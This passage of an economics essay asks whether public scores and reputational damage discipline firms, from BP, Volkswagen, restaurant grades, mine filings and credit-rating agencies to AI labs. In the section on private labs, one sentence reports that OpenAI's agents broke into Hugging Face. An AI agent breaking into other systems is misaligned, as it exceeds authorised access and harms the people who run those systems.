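In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP's share price halved in about two months. It is hard to tell how much of that fall reflected damage to BP's reputation, because it also reflected expected legal and clean-up costs, and nobody knew at the time how large those would be. BP eventually put them at around $65 billion. Petrol sales are therefore better evidence of the reputational damage.

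*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) compared BP's American stations with those of other brands. In the month after the spill, margins at BP stations fell by 2.9 cents a gallon and the volume sold fell by 4.2%. Petrol retailing has thin margins, so even small falls can cut profit sharply. The monthly gross profit of a station selling 100,000 gallons at a margin of 15 cents would have dropped from $15,000 to about $11,600. Most BP stations belonged to independent dealers, so some of the loss fell on small businesses that had no part in the spill.

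The spill didn't affect the quality of BP's petrol, so it gave drivers no new reason to worry about their engines. Some drivers lived on the Gulf coast and had suffered from the spill, but the others were most likely angry on behalf of other people or wildlife. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that customers don't punish a firm for harming outsiders.

The protest also took little effort, since another station was often just down the road. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch almost as easily. Switching would cost much more for a company that has built its software around one lab's model.

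From 2000 to 2008, BP ran a "Beyond Petroleum" advertising campaign that presented it as a greener kind of oil company. Barrage and colleagues found that BP's petrol prices fell less where it had advertised more. In Klein and Leffler's model, brand advertising helps keep a firm honest because a firm that cheats forfeits the money it spent. BP's advertising seems instead to have protected it. BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, which would explain part of the pattern, but the economists conclude that a firm may have good reason to buy green advertising without becoming any greener. An AI lab that advertises its concern for safety could get the same protection.

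In September 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People other than the cars' owners breathed most of the fumes. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, and its costs for fines, buybacks and repairs later passed €30 billion.

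But the owners had been cheated too. They had paid for a "clean" diesel and now had a car that was harder to sell and needed a repair that might make it perform worse. Strittmatter and Lechner (2020), in *Sorting in the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal*, studied online adverts for used cars. More Volkswagen diesels came up for sale after the news, and asking prices fell for the cars most likely to contain the software. Some sellers may have been ashamed of driving a dirty car and others probably wanted to sell before the price fell further, but we can't tell these motives apart from the adverts.

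The damage also spread to companies that regulators had not accused. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, estimates that the scandal reduced the American sales of BMW and Mercedes-Benz. This suggests that buyers were protecting themselves because they no longer trusted what German carmakers said about their engines. A wish to punish Volkswagen for polluting would have given them no reason to avoid a BMW, although buyers who cared deeply about clean air might also have suspected BMW of cheating in the same way. Worldwide, the Volkswagen group sold more vehicles in 2016 than in 2014, so customers did not abandon it for long.

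Alexander and Arlen's account of reputation fits Volkswagen better than BP. They argue that counterparties respond to what a case reveals about the risk of dealing with the firm, such as whether managers took part and how good its controls were. On this view, a conviction adds nothing if a settlement would have revealed the same facts. The account fits Volkswagen because customers learned that the company had lied to them about the product. But some drivers avoided BP stations after the spill, even though it gave them almost no new information about the petrol. Customers therefore seem to act on conscience as well as risk, though the BP figures suggest that the effect of conscience is fairly weak.

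### Share prices after AI incidents

In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advert for its chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. The mistake hurt no one, but investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. An event study would have recorded this as one of the costliest AI failures ever. Large price falls after AI incidents could therefore mostly reflect doubts about the product.

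Research on AI incidents is still thin. Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI companies tell investors. Investors may have already taken the risk into account. If so, a small reaction doesn't mean a small cost, since an event study only measures the part of the cost that investors had not expected. Companies could also be disclosing mainly risks that are common and cost little. Neither explanation shows whether investors care about harm to outsiders.

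*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, 21% after AI incidents, in a sample of five American firms. With so few firms, one in serious trouble could produce most of the average, so the figure shouldn't be applied to other firms.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they discuss, then tests whether shares that are more exposed to news about a given risk earn different returns over time. The study found consistent results only for misinformation, with no reliable effect for privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm. Even the misinformation result may reflect investors responding to regulation rather than to angry customers, because the study links heavy coverage of that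 topic to greater policy attention and clearer regulation.

AI news can also distort event studies. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that news about one AI company can move its whole industry and sometimes the whole market, including the index that researchers use as a benchmark. Suppose an incident at one developer lowers its share price by 4% and the market by 1%, because investors expect stricter rules for everyone. With a β of 1, an event study would measure a loss of only 3%. If the developer's rivals fell by 3%, comparing it with them would show a loss of only 1%. Measuring Volkswagen's losses against BMW would have caused the same problem.

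The size of the companies is a further obstacle. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares typically move by 1.5% a day, its value typically changes by $45 billion a day. A scandal that cost it $5 billion in future business would be impossible to see in the share price, though $5 billion would pay for a great deal of safety work. Researchers can partly get around this by averaging across many incidents, as the pollution studies do, but only if the incidents are similar enough for the average to be meaningful.

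### Labs without a share price

Several of the most important AI labs have no share price of their own. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI to SpaceX, so either parent's share price also reflects businesses such as search advertising or rockets. Allmendinger and colleagues, who used company filings up to September 2026, had to leave out OpenAI and Anthropic because both were private. This leaves a large gap, since OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents they collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US securities regulator.

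OpenAI had no share price to fall when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Microsoft is publicly traded and owns a large stake in OpenAI, but a loss that was large for OpenAI could be too small relative to the rest of Microsoft's business to show in Microsoft's share price.

Private labs get valuations when they raise money, but these come months apart, and investors are also reacting to new models, revenue and the mood of the market. A lab could suffer reputational damage in March and still raise money at a higher valuation in June because its sales had doubled. Nobody could tell how much higher the valuation would have been without the damage.

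## Experiments and natural experiments on published scores

Even if an AI lab has no share price, outsiders can count some of what its systems do, such as misclassifying faces or producing sexualised images of real people. Researchers can therefore measure a firm's conduct directly, before and after someone publishes a score that the firm did not ask for. They also need a comparison group, because conduct changes for other reasons too. If injuries fall by 20% at mines that face a new rule and by 9% at mines that don't, researchers attribute the difference of 11 percentage points to the rule. This is valid only if injuries in both groups would have changed alike without the rule. A randomised trial makes that likely by assigning firms to groups by lot. In a natural experiment, researchers rely on a change that the firms did not choose, and have to argue that the groups were similar.

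### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Los Angeles County already inspected restaurants for hygiene, and a month later its board of supervisors voted to make them display the results in the window as a letter grade. The rule took effect in January 1998.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the grades were introduced. Before the grades, a restaurant's hygiene score had made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards an A restaurant took about 5% more than a B restaurant. They estimated both effects by comparing restaurants at different stages, which was possible because inspectors took months to reach every restaurant and some cities made display compulsory later than others. Scores might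 have risen only because inspectors became more lenient, so the most important result was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited the illness figure in support, but later research undermined it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added decades of illness reports. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Egg producers introduced stricter safety measures, and illness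 was already falling when the first grades were posted. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of grading. In 1998 salmonella rates fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, yet the estimated effects were the same size.

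They also found an error in the model. It allowed food-related and other digestive admissions to follow different trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend everywhere else. The effect of this is easiest to see when the rest of Southern California is the comparison group. The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small:

| Change after grading began | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
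|---|---|---|
| Food-related admissions | −19 | −19 |
| Other digestive admissions | +8 | +9 |

Admissions in the two areas moved together, so grading can account for almost none of the change. The original model instead averaged the two opposite trends outside Los Angeles into a single fall of about 5 points. The change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles was about 15 points below that average, and the change in other admissions was about 14 points above it. The model included both gaps in its estimate of the benefit of grading. Correcting the error reduces the estimated effect but doesn't eliminate it when Los Angeles is compared with the whole of California. The effect disappears when the comparison is with Southern California, or when the analysis includes campylobacter, the other main cause of bacterial food poisoning.

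In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by a decline relative to central and northern California, but agreed that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the grades would then have needed to take full effect in ten counties at once, before inspectors had visited all 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The end of an outbreak seems a much more likely explanation for the decline. However, failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there was none. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that the better research designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the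 hospital admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

### A randomised trial in King County

When King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant grades in 2017, researchers divided the county into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness and randomly chose the order in which the regions would get grades. Regions still waiting for grades served as comparison groups. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found no benefit to health. Reported illnesses rose by 0.15 per 10,000 people with grading, a 14% increase that could easily be chance. The data were consistent with a fall of at most 7%.

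The researchers also sent a separate team, trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, to watch how kitchens handled food. This team gave no grades and told restaurants nothing, so it had no reason to be lenient. It recorded 3% more violations in graded regions than in ungraded ones, a difference that is again indistinguishable from zero. The county's own inspectors, however, cited far fewer of the serious violations that determined the grade, but about as many minor ones as before. The most likely explanation is that inspectors became reluctant to record faults that would now lower a restaurant's grade, which would have made the scheme look successful when judged by its own scores.

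The trial covered little more than a year, so it could have missed a slow improvement. Encouragingly, health officials confirmed more outbreaks from customers' complaints after grading began, possibly because the signs in restaurant windows linked to instructions for reporting illness. But most of this increase came from one region in the first quarter, when the launch was in the news.

Reputation should discipline restaurants easily, because diners both bear the risk and pay the bill. *Digitizing Disclosure* finds that showing hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a second warning less likely. But the second warning also depended on an inspector's judgement, so the evidence that scores affect sales is much stronger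 than the evidence that they make food safer.

### Mine safety records in financial filings

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet (2016). Congress responded with a rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to include their safety citations in their regular financial reports. They also had to file a special notice whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which is issued for a particularly serious breach.

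The Dodd-Frank rule took mine-safety information that was already on a government website and put it in financial reports, where investors would see it, so it comes close to a pure test of publicity. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compares mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* The drop in productivity suggests that companies changed how they worked. Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be under-reporting, but government inspectors issue the citations.

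Legal pressure is the main rival explanation. Within weeks of the disaster, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) sent inspectors to 57 coal mines with worrying records, and it continued these special inspections for years. Coal Age's *Main Says Enforcement Strategies Are Working* reports that violations per inspection hour fell by 13% after a mine's first special inspection, about the same as the effect credited to disclosure. Mines chosen for their bad records tend to improve anyway, so part of that 13% would probably have happened without the inspections. The comparison mines had the same regulator, so a general crackdown would have affected both groups. Enforcement could explain the gap between them only if it fell more heavily on the mines of SEC-registered companies. This is possible, since those companies were also the ones in the news.

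Investors seem to have noticed the filings. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a special notice, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website, and funds devoted to socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse with the notice. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average fall after disclosure of an imminent danger order at only 0.39%, so the size of the reaction depends on the measure used. Investors may also have been thinking about fines and closed mines rather than injured miners, in which case the filings made legal pressure more effective instead of replacing it.

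The rule left out every mine whose owner was not registered with the SEC. The lawyer Karen Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that this burdens some companies while exempting others that do the same work. The result also does not show that every kind of social disclosure would work. *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (Christensen, 2022) calls a broad mandate premature, although Christensen's own study is among the best evidence in favour of one.

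The mine rule lists facts that a company must report, whereas US securities law requires companies to disclose AI risks only if a reasonable investor would consider them important. Under that standard, companies mostly disclose risks that could cost investors money. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases where the harm was to society at large, such as damage to the flow of reliable information. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

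### Public grades for polluters

Unlike miners, who deal directly with the companies that employ them, most people harmed by water pollution are outsiders. In June 1995 Indonesia began publishing grades for factories under its Program for Pollution Control, Evaluation and Rating (PROPER). The colour grades ran from gold to black, and the two lowest, red and black, went to plants that fell short of legal standards. The scheme collapsed in the financial crisis of 1998, and the government later revived it.

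García López, Sterner and Afsah (2009), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, compared rated plants with a control group. They estimated that the rating programme reduced two standard measures of organic pollution in waste water by about 32%. The response began immediately, continued over the following months, and was strongest among plants with poor compliance records. This is a large effect for a harm that falls on outsiders. However, the study measured concentrations, which a plant can lower by adding clean water, so total pollution may have fallen by less.

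Garcia, Afsah and Sterner (2008) point out in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* that PROPER itself imposed no penalties and gave no rewards beyond publicity. But it was a government scheme, so a manager whose factory was graded red or black knew that officials were aware it was breaking the law, and could reasonably have expected fines. A private rater who published the same grades might have had less effect.

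*How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* uses a survey of the rated plants and finds that PROPER worked largely by giving managers new information about their emissions and how to reduce them, so some of the improvement had little to do with shame. The survey also suggests this information worked together with outside pressure. Where managers could save money by wasting less, a private report might have achieved part of the same result.

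In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied KLD, a private rater that graded American companies for socially responsible investors. When KLD expanded its coverage, many companies received a first environmental rating without asking for one. Those rated poorly then improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none. The improvement came mainly from companies that were in heavily regulated industries or had inexpensive ways to improve. A poor rating may therefore have worked partly as a warning that regulators would act next. The study gives much less reason to expect a response where no regulator is likely to act and the remedy is expensive, as with many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

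### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, since the best surgeons often treat the hardest cases. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with similar patients in states that published nothing. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania operated on healthier patients than before. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, and spending rose. Ho and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the report cards reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients.

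An invented example shows why the adjustment did not prevent this. A surgeon has 90 patients with a 1% risk of dying and ten with a 20% risk, so on average 2.9 will die. Suppose the official formula misses some of what makes the ten so ill and puts their risk at 10%. It then predicts only 1.9 deaths, and the surgeon looks about 50% worse than average. If the surgeon turns the ten patients away, the predicted and likely number of deaths are both 0.9. The surgeon now looks average without having improved, and ten people have lost an operation that might have saved them.

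The same can happen wherever the firm knows more about its cases than the scorer does. Phillip Leslie, who had studied the Los Angeles grades, warned in Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the grade rested on poor criteria. An AI lab could favour tests its models are likely to pass.

### Naming companies for biased face analysis

The best-known test of a published score on AI products dates from 2018. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and published the results with the companies' names. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that they checked the error rate for each demographic group and found severe differences. All three products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin.

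In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test a few months later and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The error rates of the three named companies for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. For the same group, Amazon's error rate was 31% and Kairos's was 22.5%. No law limited such errors at the time, so legal pressure explains little of the change, though the companies may have feared future rules.

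The comparison behind this result is too weak to prove that naming a company works, though people often cite it as proof. The researchers tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether their products had also been improving, and five companies are too few to rule out chance. Still, the named companies did badly on a specific test and then much better on it within months, which is hard to explain without the audit.

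*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, gives some support. It tested face-analysis products on a new set of celebrity photographs, and the companies that earlier audits had covered again showed smaller gaps between groups. These companies now included Amazon, which had released an updated product after the criticism. But Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which auditors had already embarrassed them. This suggests that companies may fix the faults that audits publicize and leave similar faults elsewhere.

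Evidence of this kind has lagged behind the release of AI products. Twitter largely stopped using an algorithm for cropping photographs after outside researchers and its own staff found that it favoured white faces. The case has no comparison group, and Twitter had already joined the investigation, so it is difficult to say how much the publicity contributed. Researchers now audit language models frequently, but a repeated test that follows both named and unnamed companies from the start would provide much better evidence of whether naming works.

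### What the effective scores had in common

| Scheme | What the score measured | How firms could improve it | Main audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | An inspector's view of the kitchen | Constant care by staff, or a lenient inspector | Diners | Sales responded; no clear fall in illness |
| Mine safety filings | Citations and injuries | Safer work, at some cost in output | Investors | 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries |
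| PROPER | Pollution in waste water | Often simple changes at the plant | Officials and the public | About 32% lower concentrations |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Adjusted death rates | Better surgery, or healthier patients | Patients and their doctors | Worse outcomes for sicker patients |
| Face-analysis audit | Errors by skin type and gender | An updated model | Press and business customers | Errors down 18 to 30 points for one group |

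The face-analysis audit and PROPER produced the largest changes. Both scored named companies on a particular fault, and many of the companies could correct it fairly cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel's results also suggest that a cheap remedy matters. Naming companies matters because customers and investors can't react to an industry average. Even within a single brand, blame falls unevenly. Jin and Leslie's *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name. A grade in each branch's own window makes that harder.

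Publishing a score repeatedly gives a firm a reason to fix a fault and keep it fixed, and lets the public see whether anything changed. But none of these studies compared repeated scores with a single one, so this is a reasonable inference rather than a finding. An audience with power seems to matter more when the victims are outsiders. In Indonesia the government read the same grades as the factories' neighbours, and mine owners had to answer to funds that could sell their shares.

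Restaurant grades had almost all of these advantages. They named each restaurant, inspectors came back regularly, and customers could eat elsewhere. The King County trial still found no improvement in food handling. A score therefore also has to be hard to improve without correcting the fault. Outside tests of an AI product can meet this requirement better than assessments based on a lab's own account, particularly if the lab doesn't know the questions in advance. Grades for a whole company's approach to safety meet it less well, because they combine many judgements and a poor mark may not point to any one thing the lab could fix by the next edition.

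## Credit ratings and the problem of graders paid by the graded

Credit rating agencies have graded whole companies for more than a century. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. A credit rating is an opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. On S&P's scale, AAA is the best grade and D means the borrower has defaulted. Each step, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

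Lenders who read credit ratings lose money when a borrower defaults, so they have good reason to care whether the ratings are accurate. Reputation should therefore work better here than it does for pollution grades or AI safety scores. But the borrower, known as the issuer, normally chooses the rating agency and pays it.

### Why issuers want a good rating

Ratings let investors compare tens of thousands of bonds on one scale. Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that many investors are also subject to rules based on them. Some pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers' capital requirements depend on the ratings of their holdings. If an agency cuts a bond from BBB− to BB+, a fund restricted to investment-grade bonds can't buy it, even if its manager thinks the agency is wrong.

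Small changes in these rules can matter a lot to an issuer. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. It then switched to the middle rating of three, including Fitch's. A bond that S&P rated junk and Moody's rated investment grade could now count as investment grade if Fitch agreed with Moody's.

Investors have come to rely more on ratings since the financial crisis. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2018, revised 2022) examined the mandates of bond funds, which set out what a manager may buy. By 2020, 94% of American funds and 65% of European funds used ratings in some way. In the earlier model of voluntary schemes, such mandates create a large penalty for staying out.

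Companies change how they finance themselves in response to credit ratings. *Credit ratings and capital structure* (Kisgen, 2006) found that firms close to an upgrade or a downgrade issue less debt relative to equity than firms in the middle of a rating band. *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (Kisgen, 2009) found that in the year after a downgrade, firms issued less net debt relative to equity than other firms did, by about 1.5% to 2% of their assets. Firms that had fallen to speculative grade were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt. Upgrades made no difference, as one would expect if companies try to keep a minimum rating and relax once they have it.

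A downgraded company is often in trouble, though, and might have borrowed less anyway. Better evidence comes from 2006, when Moody's revised several of the adjustments it makes to companies' reported debt before rating them. Kisgen (2018), in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*, found that the companies most affected by the revision changed their financing and investment afterward. The revision had not changed their ability to repay their debts, so their response is hard to explain except as an attempt to protect their ratings.

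*Credit watch and capital structure* (Kemper and Rao, 2013) found that firms facing a possible downgrade issued more debt relative to equity, the opposite of what Kisgen's account predicts, and concluded that ratings are probably a secondary influence on financing. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. But the response to the Moody's revision is good evidence that companies will change real decisions because of a score when other people's rules tie money to it.

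### When a rater's reputation fails to keep it honest

Rating agencies used to charge investors for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Investors want accurate ratings and issuers want high ones, but the agencies argue that it would hurt their business to please issuers, because nobody would pay for a rating that investors had stopped believing. According to an analyst cited by Becker and Milbourn, S&P's position in June 2007 was that "reputation is more important than revenues".

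Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, which appeared in its final form in 2012, model when this argument holds. An agency examines a bond and gets a signal, correct with probability e, of whether the bond is good or bad. Good bonds never default, and bad ones default with probability p. Suppose the signal is bad. If the agency reports this, the issuer declines to buy the rating and the agency earns nothing. If the agency calls the bond good, it collects a fee φ. But if the bond then defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits worth ρ. The chance of this is e × p, so the agency inflates the rating when:

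φ > e × p × ρ

Suppose a rating agency's fee is $1 million, it would lose future profits worth $10 million if caught lying, its signal of a bond's quality is right 90% of the time and a bad bond has a 20% chance of default. A lie costs the agency $1.8 million on average, more than the fee, so it tells the truth. In a boom, rising prices help even weak borrowers repay their debts. If the chance of default drops to 5%, a lie costs only $450,000 on average and the agency inflates the rating, although its fee and motives have not changed. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in booms, when they are least likely to be caught.

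Some investors in the model understand the conflict of interest and discount the ratings. Others trust the ratings, and the more of them there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good one. A fund manager may trust ratings because checking a bond is expensive and the manager's pay depends little on how it performs. A rule requiring managers to buy only highly rated bonds can have the same effect, so the mandates that make issuers care about ratings can also make investors less likely to question them.

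Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, argue that whether reputation disciplines a rating agency depends on where the agency earns its money. If complex products, such as securities built from thousands of mortgages, bring in only a small share of its income, a scandal over one of them would endanger far more income than the product earns, so reputation disciplines the agency. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough to make a false AAA believable, it always inflates ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as a cycle in which an agency builds trust with accurate ratings and later exploits it.

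Moody's revenue and ratings fit this prediction. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of bonds that Moody's rated from 1980 to 2010. From 2000 to 2008, complex securities brought Moody's more revenue than any other kind of product, and they defaulted unusually often at every grade. Bonds issued by public bodies brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often than other bonds with the same grade. The complex securities were also newer and harder to judge, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to revenue.

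### Shopping for the best grade

Even honest agencies can produce inflated ratings if issuers choose which ones to publish. Suppose each agency independently mistakes a bad bond for a good one 10% of the time. If issuers can consult two agencies and publish only the better result, 19% of bad bonds will get a good rating. With three agencies, the figure is 27%. Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, adds that this practice may distort what agencies are willing to say, since an agency with strict standards won't get hired.

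Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies often serve the market worse than one. A second agency can give investors more information, but it also gives issuers another chance to shop for a favorable rating. The harm from shopping often outweighs the benefit of the information because trusting investors don't ask why a bond has only one rating.

Shopping for ratings is especially easy with structured securities, which are claims on a pool of loans. The bank that arranges the deal divides the pool's payments into layers called tranches, and losses hit the lowest tranche first. If 30% of the pool sits below the top tranche, investors in that tranche lose nothing until the pool has lost 30% of its value. An agency decides how thick this cushion must be for the top tranche to earn an AAA. On a $1 billion pool, an agency that asks for 25% instead of 30% lets the bank sell another $50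 million of AAA bonds. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) explains that for securities backed by commercial mortgages, agencies do a preliminary analysis and tell the bank what cushion they would require before it decides which of them to hire. The analysis therefore works much like a bid for the job.

A few banks also controlled most of the work. Bolton and colleagues cite SEC figures showing that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An agency that annoyed one of them could lose a noticeable share of its revenue. Any assessor that relied on fees from the leading AI labs would depend on even fewer clients.

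### What happened when payment or competition changed

The models show how inflation could happen. Four studies use changes in the market to find out whether it did.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied S&P's switch to charging issuers in July 1974. Moody's already charged issuers, so its ratings of the same bonds show what would have happened to ratings anyway. For corporate bonds issued between 1971 and the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, they rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had most reason to be generous, because the fee was likely to be large or the issuer badly needed a better grade.

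The average increase was modest. Jiang and colleagues put it at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P may also have been too strict before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that charged investors. On this reading, issuers gave the agencies better information and the higher ratings were deserved. That could be true of the average bond. It explains less well why the increase appeared only where the conflict of interest was greatest, although weaker issuers may also have had more good news to share.

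Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which had been much smaller than S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch supplied fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where its share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond prices and worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

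Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. To check this, Becker and Milbourn predicted defaults from company accounts instead of ratings, and the accounts worked no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had given S&P and Moody's a reason to stay honest, as in Klein and Leffler's model. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using a different method to control for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. It is therefore disputed whether competition inflates ordinary corporate ratings.

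The evidence on structured securities is stronger. In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P found inconsistencies in how it rated "fusion" deals, a type of commercial mortgage security that combines large and small loans. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was nearly complete, and the deal collapsed. Issuers then stopped hiring S&P for fusion deals for more than a year.

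Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, compared S&P's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same securities, and found that S&P became more lenient after losing business and then recovered part of it. If reputation worked as the agencies claim, S&P would have become more careful instead. In the paper's 2016 draft, S&P's ratings were on average 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than those of Moody's and Fitch. An average gap of 0.2 would result if S&P rated one security in five a full notch higher and the rest the same. The gap was larger for big deals and for frequent issuers. S&P's ratings of other commercial mortgage securities, where it had not lost business, did not become more lenient.

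This episode shows that a rating agency has a reputation both with investors, who want it to be accurate, and with issuers, who want it to be generous and not to wreck a deal at the last minute. Issuers pay the agency, so their opinion determined how S&P recovered. S&P had regained some of its market by the time the SEC brought proceedings against it in 2015 over its conduct, including its new rating criteria.

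Competition seems to have the opposite effect when the new agency's customers are investors. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charged investors rather than issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes became more informative. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P by recognizing a change in credit risk first, while Fitch could take S&P's clients by rating them more generously. A rater that doesn't need the graded firm's money can therefore improve the work of one that does, even if it stays small. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those where news was already causing more frequent rating changes.

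### The mortgage failures and the reforms that followed

The agencies' best-known failure came in 2007 and 2008, when many securities backed by subprime mortgages collapsed. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities Aaa, its top grade, between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006.

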